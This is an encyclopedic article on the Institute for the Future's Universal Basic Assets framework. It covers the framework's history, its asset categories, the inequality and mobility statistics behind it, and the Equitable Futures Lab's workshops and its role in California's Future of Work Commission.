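# Universal Basic Assets and the Equitable Futures work of the Institute for the Future

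## What Universal Basic Assets is and where it came from

Universal Basic Assets (UBA) is a framework for reducing economic inequality, published in 2017 by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a non-profit forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California. It identifies a basic set of resources that IFTF believes everyone should have access to. The usual examples are housing, health care, education and financial security, but the set also includes data, know-how and power. IFTF argues that wages no longer reliably provide security, so a fairer economy has to distribute the things that produce income as well as income itself.

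According to Institute for the Future's *What We Do*, former researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, founded IFTF in 1968 with a Ford Foundation grant. IFTF practises foresight, which means thinking in a structured way about several possible futures to guide present choices. Marina Gorbis, who introduced UBA, has led the organisation since 2006 and still held the post when she spoke at a university workshop described in Arizona State University's *Leading Futurist Discusses the Past, Present and Future of Futures* (2025). Gorbis does not think anyone can predict the future. In Walker Art Center's *The More Equitable Future Begins in the Imagination*, an essay for a 2019 exhibition catalogue, she wrote that the value of futures thinking lies in imagining what could be. UBA is an exercise in imagining what could be, but it relies on one forecast, that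 machines will let companies produce more with fewer workers and that the gains will go to the owners.

### Basic income and basic services

When Gorbis proposed UBA, the debate about automation and inequality was mostly about cash. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, defines universal basic income (UBI) as a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, whatever their wealth or employment. In *Universalism in the Next Era* (2019), the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki traces versions of the idea to the seventeenth century but says it became a topic of global debate in 2015. Finland then ran a national trial that paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month and let them keep the money if they found work. Demos Helsinki points out that the trial was not strictly a test of UBI because it covered only people without jobs.

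Universal basic services (UBS) means free or cheap public provision of necessities for everyone. In October 2017, the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London published a proposal under that name, calling for investment in affordable housing, free bus travel, free meals for people at risk, and access to basic services by telephone and online. The London institute estimated that this would cost £42 billion a year (about 2.3 per cent of Britain's national output), compared with £250 billion (about 13 per cent) for a UBI.

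The London proposal appeared six months after Gorbis's first essay on UBA, so she cannot have been responding to it. She had UBI in mind. Demos Helsinki later compared UBI, UBS and UBA. In its view, UBI relies on money, UBS on money and public services, and UBA on a variety of assets that individuals, governments or communities may own.

### From research on gig work to a manifesto

UBA came out of the Workable Futures Initiative, an IFTF programme on how technology was changing jobs. The programme dealt mainly with online platforms such as Uber and Upwork, through which people pick up paid tasks without being anyone's employee. In *The Workable Futures Initiative*, IFTF said it aimed to deepen public understanding of new work patterns, encourage better-designed platforms, and contribute to public policy. The programme dates from 2015. In *IFTF and the U.S. Department of Labor*, IFTF staff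 call it new when they describe presenting it at a workshop in the department, and the press list in IFTF's *Workable Futures Initiative* dates the department's own blog post on the subject to July 2015. The programme's advisory council included executives of Google and Upwork, the president of the Service Employees International Union, and Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor of California.

In October 2015 IFTF convened more than 70 technologists, thinkers and "social inventors". It drew ten recommendations from the meeting and published them as *10 Strategies for a Workable Future* (Institute for the Future, 2016). A few point towards UBA, including benefits that follow workers from job to job and platforms that combine investor ownership with a commons, a resource that a community governs by its own rules. During 2016 IFTF added ethnographic research, studies of platform economics and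 a series of hackathons. In *Voices of Workable Futures*, Avery, Baskin and colleagues (2016) described the purpose of the whole effort as equitable opportunities and "sustainable livelihoods", a phrase that IFTF reused in the UBA manifesto. However, all ten strategies concern platforms and the people who work on them. A portable benefit offers little to someone with no job and no prospect of one, whereas UBA is not tied to work at all.

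Gorbis explained that step most fully in *To fix income inequality, we need more than UBI*, published in Quartz in October 2017. She defines assets there as the primary resources that people can use to generate income, from company shares and land to education and social connections. The most important asset has changed over American history. In the nineteenth century it was farmland, which the Homestead Act of 1862 spread by letting settlers claim up to 160 acres each. By the 1950s it was a job with a pension and health insurance, like those at General Motors, and organised labour spread such jobs. Gorbis argues that the platform economy is now doing away with that kind of job while data, artificial intelligence tools and online reputations become sources of wealth. No institution yet distributes these as the Homestead Act distributed land. In *Universal Basic Assets*, an article on the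 Institute for the Future's blog, she called the difficulty "a race against the institution" more than a race against the machine, because American benefits still assume that everybody works for a large company.

The parallel is open to doubt even if the history is accurate. Only one family could farm a 160-acre claim at a time, whereas any number of people can use the same software. Gorbis would presumably reply that this difference is why the new assets need their own category, which the framework provides.

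### Dating the proposal

UBA dates from at least 2017, although writers often date it to 2018 or 2019. The press list in *Universal Basic Assets*, IFTF's main page on the framework, begins with an essay that Gorbis published on Medium on 4 April 2017. Boing Boing followed a day later and Futurism on 10 May. Gorbis discussed the idea on The Basic Income Podcast in July, and articles appeared in Arab News, Japan Today and Quartz that September and October. Fast Company covered it in April 2018, and the last item is a piece in the online magazine Ozy on 30 November 2018.

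IFTF's page gives no date for the manifesto, but Demos Helsinki says it was launched in spring 2017 and lists it under that year as *Universal Basic Assets: A Manifesto for a More Equitable Future*. The manifesto's opening fits that date, since it cites Oxfam's finding that "last year" just eight people owned as much as the poorer half of humanity, and Gorbis uses almost the same sentence in the April essay. The website Resilience reposted that essay on 16 October 2017 as *There Could Be a Real Solution to Our Broken Economy*, and the repost ends by referring readers to an IFTF working paper called "Universal Basic Assets: Manifesto and Action Plan".

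So only the month of publication is in doubt. IFTF also says that a roundtable it held in 2017 informed the manifesto. If Demos Helsinki is right about the spring date, either the roundtable met early that year or IFTF revised the text after the roundtable. The two different subtitles are consistent with a revision but do not prove one.

The later dates arose because much of the publicity came in 2018, including a July talk advertised in Commonwealth Club's *Marina Gorbis* (2018) and a December repeat of the 2017 podcast interview. IFTF also copied the manifesto's introduction to its newer website, in Institute for the Future's *Equitable Enterprise*, without changing the words "last year".

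The Institute for the Future describes the roundtable as a meeting of economists, technologists, finance experts, futurists and social innovators who were already working on ways to distribute wealth more widely. It credits 42 contributors. Several came from large foundations, including Ford, Hewlett and the Omidyar Network, and five came from the start-up Economic Space Agency. Two came from the Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for guaranteed income. One of them, Natalie Foster, had helped present the Workable Futures research at the Labor Department two years earlier. Unlike the 2015 advisory council, the list of contributors includes no trade union.

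### Three forms of ownership and eight kinds of asset

The framework sorts assets in two ways at once, by who owns them and by what they are.

Ownership has three classes. Private assets belong to individuals. In Resilience, Gorbis gives housing, land, personal money and retirement accounts as examples, and she counts several existing policies as ways of widening access to them. These include UBI and the plan of the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to pay every citizen $80,000 once, on reaching adulthood. She also mentions British and American schemes that open savings accounts for children. Public assets belong to the public collectively, and government bodies manage them. They include national parks, mineral resources, and physical and digital infrastructure. IFTF's summary adds services such as education and health.

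Open assets are the unusual class because neither a private owner nor a government holds them. Gorbis describes them as open to anyone but "governed by a defined group". To explain how they arise, she draws on John Clippinger, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab and an IFTF affiliate. In his account, founders set some starting conditions, and the rules then develop from what the participants do. His example is English common law, which grew from custom with no single point of control. A modern example is Wikipedia, whose community settled on practices for writing and editing entries that anyone can use for free.

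The scope of open assets is not entirely clear. Institute for the Future calls them "mostly digital" and lists open educational materials, scientific knowledge and artificial intelligence tools. The April essay also includes unpaid care, dinners at a parent's house and the affection of one's children, on the grounds that these too have value but no price. It is hard to see what policy would widen access to children's affection. The definition also omits resources that a community shares among its members but closes to outsiders. Michel Bauwens objects to this omission in P2P Foundation's *Universal Basic Assets*.

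The other way of sorting yields eight categories, which Gorbis lists in the Walker Art Center essay:

- spaces
- natural resources
- infrastructure
- capital
- data
- know-how
- communities
- power

According to Demos Helsinki's account of the manifesto, IFTF likens the eight assets to human rights and believes everyone should be entitled to all of them, though each may be privately, publicly or openly owned.

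A space can be private, like a house, or public, like a national park. Gorbis's essay gives Burning Man, the yearly gathering in the Nevada desert where people give and exchange things without money, as an open example, though she does not group these examples under spaces. Under the framework, people have a claim to somewhere to live, meet and rest, but that claim does not settle who should own the place. In Helsinki, according to Demos Helsinki, 45 per cent of homes are private and unregulated, 25 per cent are social housing, and 30 per cent have regulated prices. Another city could meet the same claim with a quite different mixture.

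Who should own data is disputed. Gorbis proposes in Quartz that people should own the data they generate, so that they, rather than Google or Facebook, can profit from it. This would make data a private asset. But open data, which anyone can use for free, is a standard example of an open asset. The framework allows both arrangements and has no rule for choosing between them.

The eight categories are also more abstract than the resources IFTF usually mentions when it explains UBA in a sentence. Health care and education are not listed by name, but presumably fall under infrastructure and know-how. The categories differ in kind as well, since capital can be owned and counted, while power is a relation between people. On power, Gorbis asks what new ways there are, with unions in decline, to combine the voices of people whom existing structures exclude.

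### What the framework rules out, and where UBI fits

Universal Basic Assets is a proposal to change who has access to land, capital and power, but the Institute for the Future says its framework and manifesto "do not advocate collectivizing or seizing and distributing resources". They are meant to help people identify the assets they will need, and then to guide the design of policies that widen access. Gorbis suggests mostly gradual means. She favours cooperatives and employee-owned companies, and she wants more public transport so that fewer people need a car.

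The disclaimer excludes confiscation but not taxation, since Gorbis includes redistributive taxes among the established ways of making private assets more equal, and both a UBI and an $80,000 grant would need funding.

She is friendly to UBI throughout. In the Resilience text she calls it "only the first step" towards a fairer economy. The Quartz article describes UBI as a step in the right direction, because money is an asset that buys access to other assets, but one that doesn't address the root causes of inequality. The Basic Income Podcast's *Universal Basic Assets, featuring Marina Gorbis (Rebroadcast)* (2018) likewise introduced UBI as one piece of a larger policy framework. A supporter of UBI can therefore accept UBA without giving up UBI. The disagreement is over how much cash can do. If people can buy everything that matters, a steady income is enough and the longer list of assets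 is unnecessary. Demos Helsinki compares the two approaches to a company's income statement, which records what flows in and out, and its balance sheet, which records what it has. Reputation, skill and social ties belong on the balance sheet, and people acquire them slowly, if at all, by spending money.

IFTF's plans for using the framework were much less definite at the start. Futurism's *There Is a Solution to Our Broken Economy Besides Universal Basic Income*, from May 2017, reported that IFTF planned to gather a community to create a "new economic operating system" based on UBA, to do research, particularly on open assets, and to launch experiments from which it could forecast the kind of society that might result. The article added that IFTF's members were vague about how they would put UBA into practice. By 2019 IFTF had a research group for the purpose, the Equitable Futures Lab, and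 Institute for the Future (2019) was drawing on the lab's work to help California's state government plan for the future of work.

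## The figures behind the case for assets

Gorbis starts from evidence about who receives income today and ends with a conclusion about what policy should distribute. She worded the argument differently in each of her 2017 essays, but it always runs through the same four claims:

1. A growing part of what the economy produces goes to people who own things, and a shrinking part goes to people who work.
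2. Automation will widen this split, because a company with fewer workers can pay more to its owners.
3. People's incomes differ mainly because their assets differ.
4. Policy should therefore widen access to assets as well as topping up incomes.

Gorbis argues in Quartz that income has shifted from workers to owners, citing an International Monetary Fund study which found that workers' share of national income had been falling since the 1980s. In *Time to spread the wealth*, a newspaper version of the argument, she adds that a tenth of the population owns more than 80 per cent of shares, so rising profits reach few people. She uses everyday examples to show how assets lead to income. Someone who inherits money can buy shares, a house and a good education, each of which brings in more money. Health insurance keeps people well enough to work, and the owner of a flat can let it on Airbnb. She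 also quotes the economist Thomas Piketty and colleagues, who want policy to equalise "human capital, financial capital, and bargaining power", not just redistribute income afterwards.

Whether unequal assets cause unequal incomes depends on what counts as an asset. If education, health and social connections count, almost anything that raises a person's pay is an asset, and the claim is true more or less by definition. If only shares, land and houses count, the claim could be false, and it has clear exceptions, such as a young surgeon with student loans, who has a high income and negative wealth. Much of Gorbis's evidence concerns assets in the narrow sense, such as shares and billionaires' fortunes, but she recommends policies on schools and transport, which are assets only in the broad sense. This mismatch weakens her argument more than most of the errors in her figures do.

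### The Homestead Act as a precedent

Gorbis's historical sequence runs from land to secure jobs to data and artificial intelligence (AI) tools. She argues that in the first two periods, the country balanced letting capital build up for investment against spreading enough of it to keep democracy working. The Homestead Act struck this balance for land, and unions struck it for factory jobs by winning paid holidays and a five-day week.

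To show how old the problem is, she quotes a 1785 letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that property was "absolutely concentrated in very few hands". Jefferson was writing from France and describing France, not the young United States. But he went on to draw a lesson for America, that as few people as possible should be without a little land, so the letter still supports her as a warning.

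The Homestead Act was open to adult citizens, and to immigrants who intended to become citizens, provided they had never taken up arms against the United States. Claimants paid a small fee and came to own the land after living on it and farming it for five years. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering roughly a tenth of the country's land, so Gorbis's figure of hundreds of thousands of beneficiaries is, if anything, too low. But the offer was not universal. Most Black Americans were enslaved in 1862 and gained citizenship only after the Civil War. Chinese immigrants could not claim because the law barred them from becoming citizens, and married women usually could not claim in their own right.

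Gorbis describes the land the settlers received as frontier land in the public domain. The federal government had acquired it from the Native American nations who had lived there, by war and by treaties that it often forced on them or broke. Gorbis does not mention these nations in either article.

The omission weakens both the history and its use as a precedent. The Institute for the Future says it does not want to seize and distribute resources, yet its favourite example of a successful asset policy, the Homestead Act, depended on a seizure of land. The seizure also made the policy cheap, because Washington could give land away without taxing or buying out any voter. Companies hold most of today's valuable data and software, so a government that wanted to spread them would have to pay for them, regulate their owners or build its own. The Homestead Act is good evidence that a government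 can give a productive asset to a very large number of people, but not that it can do so without anyone losing.

### Eight men and half the world

Gorbis opens her April 2017 essay in Resilience by saying that the 288 richest people owned as much as the poorest half of humanity in 2010, and that by 2016 just eight people did. A reader would conclude that the number had fallen by 97 per cent in six years.

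The two numbers come from different sets of data. In January 2017 Oxfam obtained better estimates for India and China, which lowered its estimate of the wealth of the poorest half. Oxfam said that with this data its answer a year earlier would have been nine billionaires, not the 62 it had published. Fortune (2017) gives the 2010 number on the revised data as 43. Gorbis took her 2010 figure from the older series, but it appears to be a mistake, since Oxfam's 2016 report gave 388. On consistent data the number still fell steeply, from 43 to eight, but the drop is much less startling.

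In January 2018, Oxfam used newer estimates to revise its figure for 2016 from eight people to 61, and it counted 42 for 2017. IFTF's manifesto page still gives the figure as eight.

The number fluctuates because the poorest half of the world owns so little that a modest change to the estimate for one large country can add or remove dozens of billionaires from the other side of the comparison. As PolitiFact explained when it checked the earlier figure of 62, Oxfam combines a wealth report from the bank Credit Suisse with the Forbes list of billionaires. The bank measures net wealth, which is what people own minus what they owe. An American graduate with large student loans therefore ranks below a subsistence farmer who owes nothing, and such debts lower the total for the bottom half. Exchange rates also affect the number. The Conversation points out that average wealth per adult in Australia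 fell by nearly 10 per cent in US dollars between 2012 and 2016, largely because the Australian dollar weakened.

None of this makes the inequality disappear. On exchange rates, Oxfam replied that the poorest half has held no more than 1.5 per cent of the world's wealth at any time since 2000, and PolitiFact remarked that counting 100 people instead of 62 would make little difference. That small, stable share is the finding worth keeping. In *8 men now own the same as the poorest half*, a post on Oxfam's own blog, Green (2017) called the headline number a "killer fact" for the Davos meeting, which fairly describes its purpose.

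It also has little to do with the policies Gorbis proposes. Most of the world's poorest half live outside rich countries, so employee-owned companies in California would not reach them. Her figures for American share ownership are less dramatic but more relevant to her case.

### From the bottom fifth to the top

Gorbis's other main statistic concerns children's chances of moving up. If parents' income made no difference, a child from the poorest fifth of families would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching the top fifth of their generation by adult income. The further the real chance falls below 20 per cent, the more growing up poor counts against a child.

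The American numbers go back to *Where Is the Land of Opportunity* (2014), in which Chetty, Hendren and colleagues used tax records covering more than 40 million children and their parents. For their main estimates, they took people born between 1980 and 1982 and compared their family income at about age 30 with their parents' income when the children were teenagers. The table shows Gorbis's figures beside the research.

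| Where the child grew up | Gorbis | Chetty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | not given | 13.4% |
| San Jose | not given | 12.9% |
| San Francisco | 10% | 12.2% |
| Denmark | nearly the same as for rich children | 11.7% |
| New York, Boston | 10% | 10.5% |
| United States as a whole | not given | 7.5% |
| Columbus | 5% | 4.9% |
| Atlanta | 5% | 4.5% |
| Charlotte | 5% | 4.4% |
| Memphis | 2.8% | 2.6% (2013 release) |

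Gorbis's city figures are close and, if anything, understate the contrast. She may have taken them from press coverage. Salon's *The cities where the American Dream goes to die* (2014) names the same cities in the same order, with chances "better than 10 percent" in the first group, "lower than 5 percent" in the second, and 2.8 per cent in Memphis. Gorbis gives the same numbers without "better than" and "lower than". The lower Memphis figure in the table comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ten Cities Where the Poor Can't Get Rich* (2013), which used an earlier release of the same research.

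"Charlotte" also covers nine counties in two states, according to the local radio station WFAE (2022). The station reported that later data for Mecklenburg, the county that contains the city, were less bleak. The researchers assigned children to the area where they grew up, even if they had left by the age of 30, so the figures reflect where children grew up more than local job markets.

In Resilience, Gorbis goes beyond the figures by attributing the regional gaps largely to unequal access to public schools, transport, health care and well-paying jobs. Chetty and colleagues found that high mobility was associated with five factors: less segregation, less income inequality, better schools, stronger community ties and more stable families. Only schools appear on both lists. The researchers found no systematic link between mobility and local labour market conditions. Transport has some indirect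 support, since mobility is higher where more people have short journeys to work, but the researchers used journey times as a sign of how segregated an area was. The strongest single correlate was the share of children living with one parent, which measures family structure rather than access to services.

Chetty and colleagues warn against reading any of the five factors as a cause. In a follow-up study of families who moved when their children were of different ages, Chetty and Hendren concluded that much of the variation comes from the places themselves, so growing up in San Jose instead of Charlotte probably improves a poor child's chances. The research does not show which services a city should expand. The link with community ties arguably supports UBA more than it supports Gorbis's own explanation, because the UBA framework lists communities among its eight kinds of asset.

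The top 1 per cent's share of income has little correlation with mobility, whether across American areas or across countries, though readers of her essays might suppose a stronger link. Inequality among everyone else correlates much more strongly with mobility. Mobility also has not fallen as the gap between the rich and everyone else has grown. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Mobility*, compared poor children born in 1971 with those born in 1986 and found that their chance of reaching the top fifth rose slightly, from 8.4 to 9.0 per cent.

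The Danish claim is the one clear error. In Resilience, Gorbis wrote that poor Danish children's chances of economic success are "not that different" from those of richer children. Six months later, the claim in Quartz was that their chances of reaching the top fifth are virtually the same. If that were true, close to 20 per cent of children from the poorest fifth of Danish families would reach the top fifth, but only 11.7 per cent do. Because the top fifth must contain a fifth of all children, those from the other four-fifths of families have an average chance of about 22 per cent, nearly double that of the poorest. On a scale of 100 income ranks, a child from the richest Danish families ends up about 18 places above a child from the poorest, compared with 34 places in the United States. Denmark's gap is roughly half the American one, an impressive result that the Quartz claim exaggerates.

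San Francisco and San Jose score slightly higher than Denmark on mobility, though their public services are far less extensive. The comparison is rough, because the American researchers ranked children from these cities against children nationwide, and more than a fifth of the children from a booming region can reach the national top fifth. Even so, the figures do not support a simple rule that more public services mean more mobility.

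### Work on demand and the effect of AI

Gorbis also expected that more people would earn a living from single tasks on platforms such as Uber and that machine learning would make many nine-to-five jobs obsolete.

Gorbis relied on the software company Intuit for her figures on platform work. Intuit projected that close to 9 million Americans would regularly work on demand by 2020, up from 3.2 million in 2015. She also cited a McKinsey survey that found up to 162 million independent workers in Europe and the United States, or 20 to 30 per cent of people of working age. McKinsey's definition is very wide and includes people who occasionally freelance to supplement a salary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks about people's main job, classed 6.9 per cent of workers as independent contractors in 2017 and 7.4 per cent in 2023. These figures leave out side work such as evening Uber shifts,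 so they don't show that Intuit was wrong. But they give no sign of a change comparable to the move from farms to factories, as Gorbis suggests.

There is now much better evidence on automation than she had. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of a fixed group of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do the tasks involved. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent.

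Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and this gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist with tasks.

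Firms made this adjustment mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them or cutting basic pay. French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. They found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

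People who already have a secure job are mostly keeping it, while newcomers find it harder to get one. This fits Gorbis's idea of a secure job as an asset, but it falls short of the disappearance of the nine-to-five job.

It is still uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

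Comparing occupations can show where, when and for whom hiring changed, but not how many jobs AI has created or destroyed overall. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other. Both changes widen the gap, although nobody is out of work. If AI reduced hiring everywhere by the same amount, the gap would not change. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury's DG Trésor, also concludes that such data cannot show the overall effect, partly because firms' use of AI is recent and still modest. Genre and Parpais, who analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

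Economists cannot test Gorbis's central claim with headcounts, however, because it is about owners. A firm that hires fewer graduates may pass the savings to shareholders, to its remaining staff or to customers through lower prices. To find out which, economists would need to track profits, pay and prices at firms that adopt AI, and to know who owns those firms.

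## What the Equitable Futures Lab proposed and tried

IFTF asked the Equitable Futures Lab to turn ideas about inequality into things that someone could try, by combining social science and policy analysis with public engagement and foresight. Gorbis directed both the lab and IFTF. In 2019 Anmol Chaddha was the lab's research director and Ilana Lipsett its senior programme manager. According to IFTF's *Meet Research Director Rebecca Shamash!*, Shamash joined as a research director from a Stanford centre that studies philanthropy.

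The Institute for the Future lists 14 outside advisers, including Annette Bernhardt of the labour research centre at Berkeley, Jerry Davis of the University of Michigan's business school, and Darrick Hamilton, an economist who studies the racial wealth gap. Natalie Foster and the historian Louis Hyman had already contributed to the manifesto. David Rolf, who founded a union of home-care workers in Washington state, added organised labour, which was missing from the manifesto's list of contributors.

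The Institute for the Future describes four lines of work for the lab: household debt relief, new business models, data as an asset, and virtual reality tools that let people experience inequality in the first person. The list does not include housing or education, which IFTF mentions almost every time it explains UBA.

### Data as private property or a public asset

Gorbis had argued in Quartz that individuals should own the data they generate, but the lab leaned toward public ownership. According to the Institute for the Future, the lab was exploring whether the public could own people's pooled data and receive part of what companies earn from it.

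Under personal ownership, each user could license their data to a company or withhold it, and would keep whatever the company paid. Under public profit-sharing, a government or trust would collect part of the profits and either spend the money or pay it out equally, so users would have nothing to negotiate. The public version looks more workable, because advertisers pay for patterns across millions of people and a platform loses almost nothing when one user refuses its price.

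The lab had a share of profits in mind, but its outline doesn't give a percentage, so any estimate of the benefit must assume one. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 and had about 3.58 billion daily users at the end of that year. That is about $17 per user, so a 10 per cent share would pay each user about $1.70 a year. The same share of Meta's revenue, which was about $201 billion, or $56 per user, would pay about $5.60.

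In the last quarter of 2023, Meta's revenue was about $68 for each Facebook user in the United States and Canada, compared with about $13 worldwide. Even at the higher rate, a tenth of revenue would come to less than $30 per user a year.

That amount would not make any household secure. But if the money were kept together, a tenth of Meta's profit would give a public fund about $6 billion a year from a single company, enough to matter. On these figures, the lab's version works better than Gorbis's, and the strongest reason for giving individuals rights over their data seems to be control rather than income.

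### Stakes in businesses and platforms

Gorbis wanted policies and funding that would steer capital towards cooperatives and employee-owned companies. In a worker cooperative, the workers own the firm and usually have one vote each. In an American employee stock ownership plan, a trust holds shares for the staff, so they can own the company without running it. They normally cash in their shares when they leave or retire.

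The lab extended the idea to online platforms. IFTF uses the term "Positive Platforms" for platforms that benefit the people who earn a living on them as well as investors, for example by giving workers equity. A driver with shares in a ride-hailing company would gain as the company grew. But the driver's savings and income would then depend on the same firm, and a company could offer shares in place of decent pay. IFTF says it prototyped Positive Platforms and assembled a network of people building them. The lab was also interested in neighbourhood trusts and limited-profit companies. It took business ownership further than any of its other proposals, mainly through a later research programme on existing firms.

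### Debt, baby bonds, housing and education

The lab said it was developing proposals to relieve low-income families of debts that hold them back. Debt relief fits an asset framework well, although none of the eight UBA categories mentions debt. Cancelling $5,000 of a family's debt raises its net worth as much as a $5,000 grant does, and it also ends the interest payments. The lab's outline does not specify which debts would qualify, how much relief a family would get, or whether lenders or taxpayers would bear the loss. Debt relief is also hard to call "universal", since a family that went without a car to avoid a loan would receive nothing.

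Baby bonds are trust accounts that a government opens for children and pays into until they are adults, with larger deposits for poorer families. They resemble the one-off grant to young adults that Gorbis had cited as a way to widen private ownership. Senator Cory Booker's plan would have opened an account with $1,000 for each American child and added up to $2,000 a year, for uses such as education or a first home. The Institute for the Future records that Chaddha discussed the plan on Minnesota Public Radio on 22 July 2019 with Kilolo Kijakazi of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. Hamilton, the lab's adviser, was one of the economists who developed the idea. The lab commented publicly on baby bonds but did not list them among its projects.

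The lab worked out even less for housing and education. Gorbis calls public education an economic equaliser, but neither the manifesto's introduction nor her Quartz article sets a standard of provision or a budget for education or housing. The London proposal for universal basic services, by contrast, included a list of services and a price. Lipsett spoke about the Bay Area's housing crisis on local television in August 2019. Gorbis's clearest position on education is a warning against relying on it, in a 2021 Chronicle of Philanthropy article titled "Philanthropy Should Help Create Better Jobs, Not Just Better-Trained Workers".

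The virtual reality work came closest to a practical trial. IFTF had built simulations in which people leaving prison could rehearse difficult situations, such as meeting an employer who discriminates against them. Massachusetts adopted the simulations for a pilot project with incarcerated women, a narrow use that fell short of a new distribution of assets.

### Equitable Futures Week

The lab put much of its public effort in 2019 into workshops. From 1 to 7 April it ran Equitable Futures Week with funding from the Blue Shield of California Foundation. Local groups, which IFTF called nodes, met or posted online to imagine a fairer society in 2030. They used a free toolkit by Tessa Finlev, who directed IFTF's Future for Good fellowship, and its six 2018 fellows. *Equitable Futures Toolkit* (Finlev, 2019) offers groups two ways to write "social fictions", her term for stories about the future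 that deal with social issues.

The first is a short course in foresight for colleagues who share a mission. Participants place moments of past change on a timeline that begins in 1950. They choose a future they want and sort the forces acting on it into visions that pull society towards it, present trends that push society towards it, and legacies of the past that hold society back. Then they write the future as a one-sentence scenario, map its consequences in widening rings, and turn the most exciting consequence into a newspaper headline from 2030. At the end, each person signs a letter promising one action.

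Finlev uses UBI, not UBA, as her running example. In her scenario, people register and the government sends them a UBI every month through secure digital systems. The extra money lets some of them leave their jobs for work that pays less but means more to them.

This chain is plausible, but drawing rings on a sheet of paper cannot show how many people would change jobs, and the cost of a UBI depends partly on that number. Researchers in Finland's trial could at least measure the effect on employment, because they compared people who received the money with similar people who stayed on ordinary benefits.

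The second way is a card game for people with no common mission, such as friends or students. Up to seven play. Each has a persona, for instance a farmer, a lawyer or an inventor, and a hand of cards. The cards name challenges, values and tools, with nine printed cards of each kind and blanks for local additions. A round runs as follows:

1. Players take turns to lay down a challenge, a value and a tool. With more than three players, the later ones may replace a card on the table with another of the same kind.
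2. The three cards complete a sentence about 2030. If they are "power concentrated with the wealthy", "accountability" and "cooperatives", players must imagine a society that has overcome concentrated power, organises itself around accountability and uses cooperatives everywhere.
3. Everyone has ten minutes to write a solution that suits their persona. The lawyer might give tenants the first right to buy their building, while the farmer might invent a grain store that the whole district owns.
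4. Players read their ideas aloud, the dealer picks the best, and the winner deals the next round.

The printed cards allow 729 different combinations of challenge, value and tool, so a group will not run out of prompts. Finlev bans magic, alien invasions and stories in which "everyone just decides to get along". But the dealer picks the winner by taste, and players don't have to estimate costs or say who would lose.

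The groups were very different. In Atlanta, ATL Speculative Futures arranged a public workshop. Its organisers had said beforehand, in Institute for the Future's *Equitable Futures Week in New Mexico & Atlanta, GA*, that they wanted to learn whether imagining futures could help people overcome fears of violence, destitution and hunger in a very unequal city. A Sudanese network active in the protests then under way against the government collected headlines on Facebook. One announced Africa's largest innovation hub in Al-Fashir, and another announced a primary health centre in every village. Staff at Accenture Labs, part of the consulting company, played the card game at a happy hour and produced the headline "Facebook increases life expectancy. Users not told how."

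Institute for the Future's *Equitable Futures Week Has No Boundaries*, a blog post from the week, also describes a workshop in Colombia for leaders of one of the country's oldest businesses. Their commitments included home gardens, using less plastic and promoting social innovation. The organisers commented that even small actions can make a difference. The promises were modest partly because participants signed a letter committing them to something they could do with resources they already had, which favours projects like gardens over changes in company ownership.

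IFTF's own aims for the week were modest too. The lab explained in a 13-page memo, Institute for the Future's *Equitable Futures* (2020), that it had wanted to introduce the toolkit and pilot a way of starting a worldwide network of activists. People on several continents used the toolkit during the week. Workshops like these can bring out ideas and draw in people who would never read a policy paper, but they do not test a policy, because nobody receives the money, house or shares under discussion and there is no comparison group.

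### The California commission

The lab had a more direct route to policy through California's state government. Gavin Newsom, who had sat on IFTF's advisory council in 2015, became governor in 2019 and created the Future of Work Commission by executive order on 1 May. He appointed 21 members from technology companies, unions, universities and other organisations. IFTF announced in *Future of Work Commission* (30 August 2019) that the James Irvine, Lumina, Ford and Blue Shield of California foundations had given it grants to facilitate the commission's work. IFTF planned to draw on the lab to frame the discussions around an economy in which everyone has access to "the basic assets and opportunities they need to thrive", which is very nearly a definition of UBA.

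IFTF guided the members of the California Future of Work Commission through a series of meetings, each on a particular issue. They began with the present state of work and its causes, then agreed on a vision and looked for ways to reach it. The first meeting, in September 2019, produced proposals in six areas, which the commission published in *Convening 1 Initial Proposals* (2019). The equitable distribution of wealth came first, and another area covered workers' rights over data.

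By March 2020 the California Future of Work Commission (2020) had drafted filters for its recommendations. Each recommendation should promote racial and gender equity, include every region, give workers a voice and be feasible for small and medium businesses. Each should also begin with "evidence-based testing or a pilot", a safeguard the April workshops could not accommodate. The draft marked some recommendations for 2040 "moonshot" aspirations, with intermediate goals for 2030.

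The pandemic interrupted this work. IFTF produced an interim update in April 2020, and the final report, due by the end of that year, came out at the beginning of March 2021. In it the California Future of Work Commission called for a new "Social Compact" for work and workers by 2030. The compact had five goals:

- a job for everyone who wants to work
- an end to poverty among people who work
- a modern system of benefits and social protection for workers
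- better jobs, and a larger share of good ones
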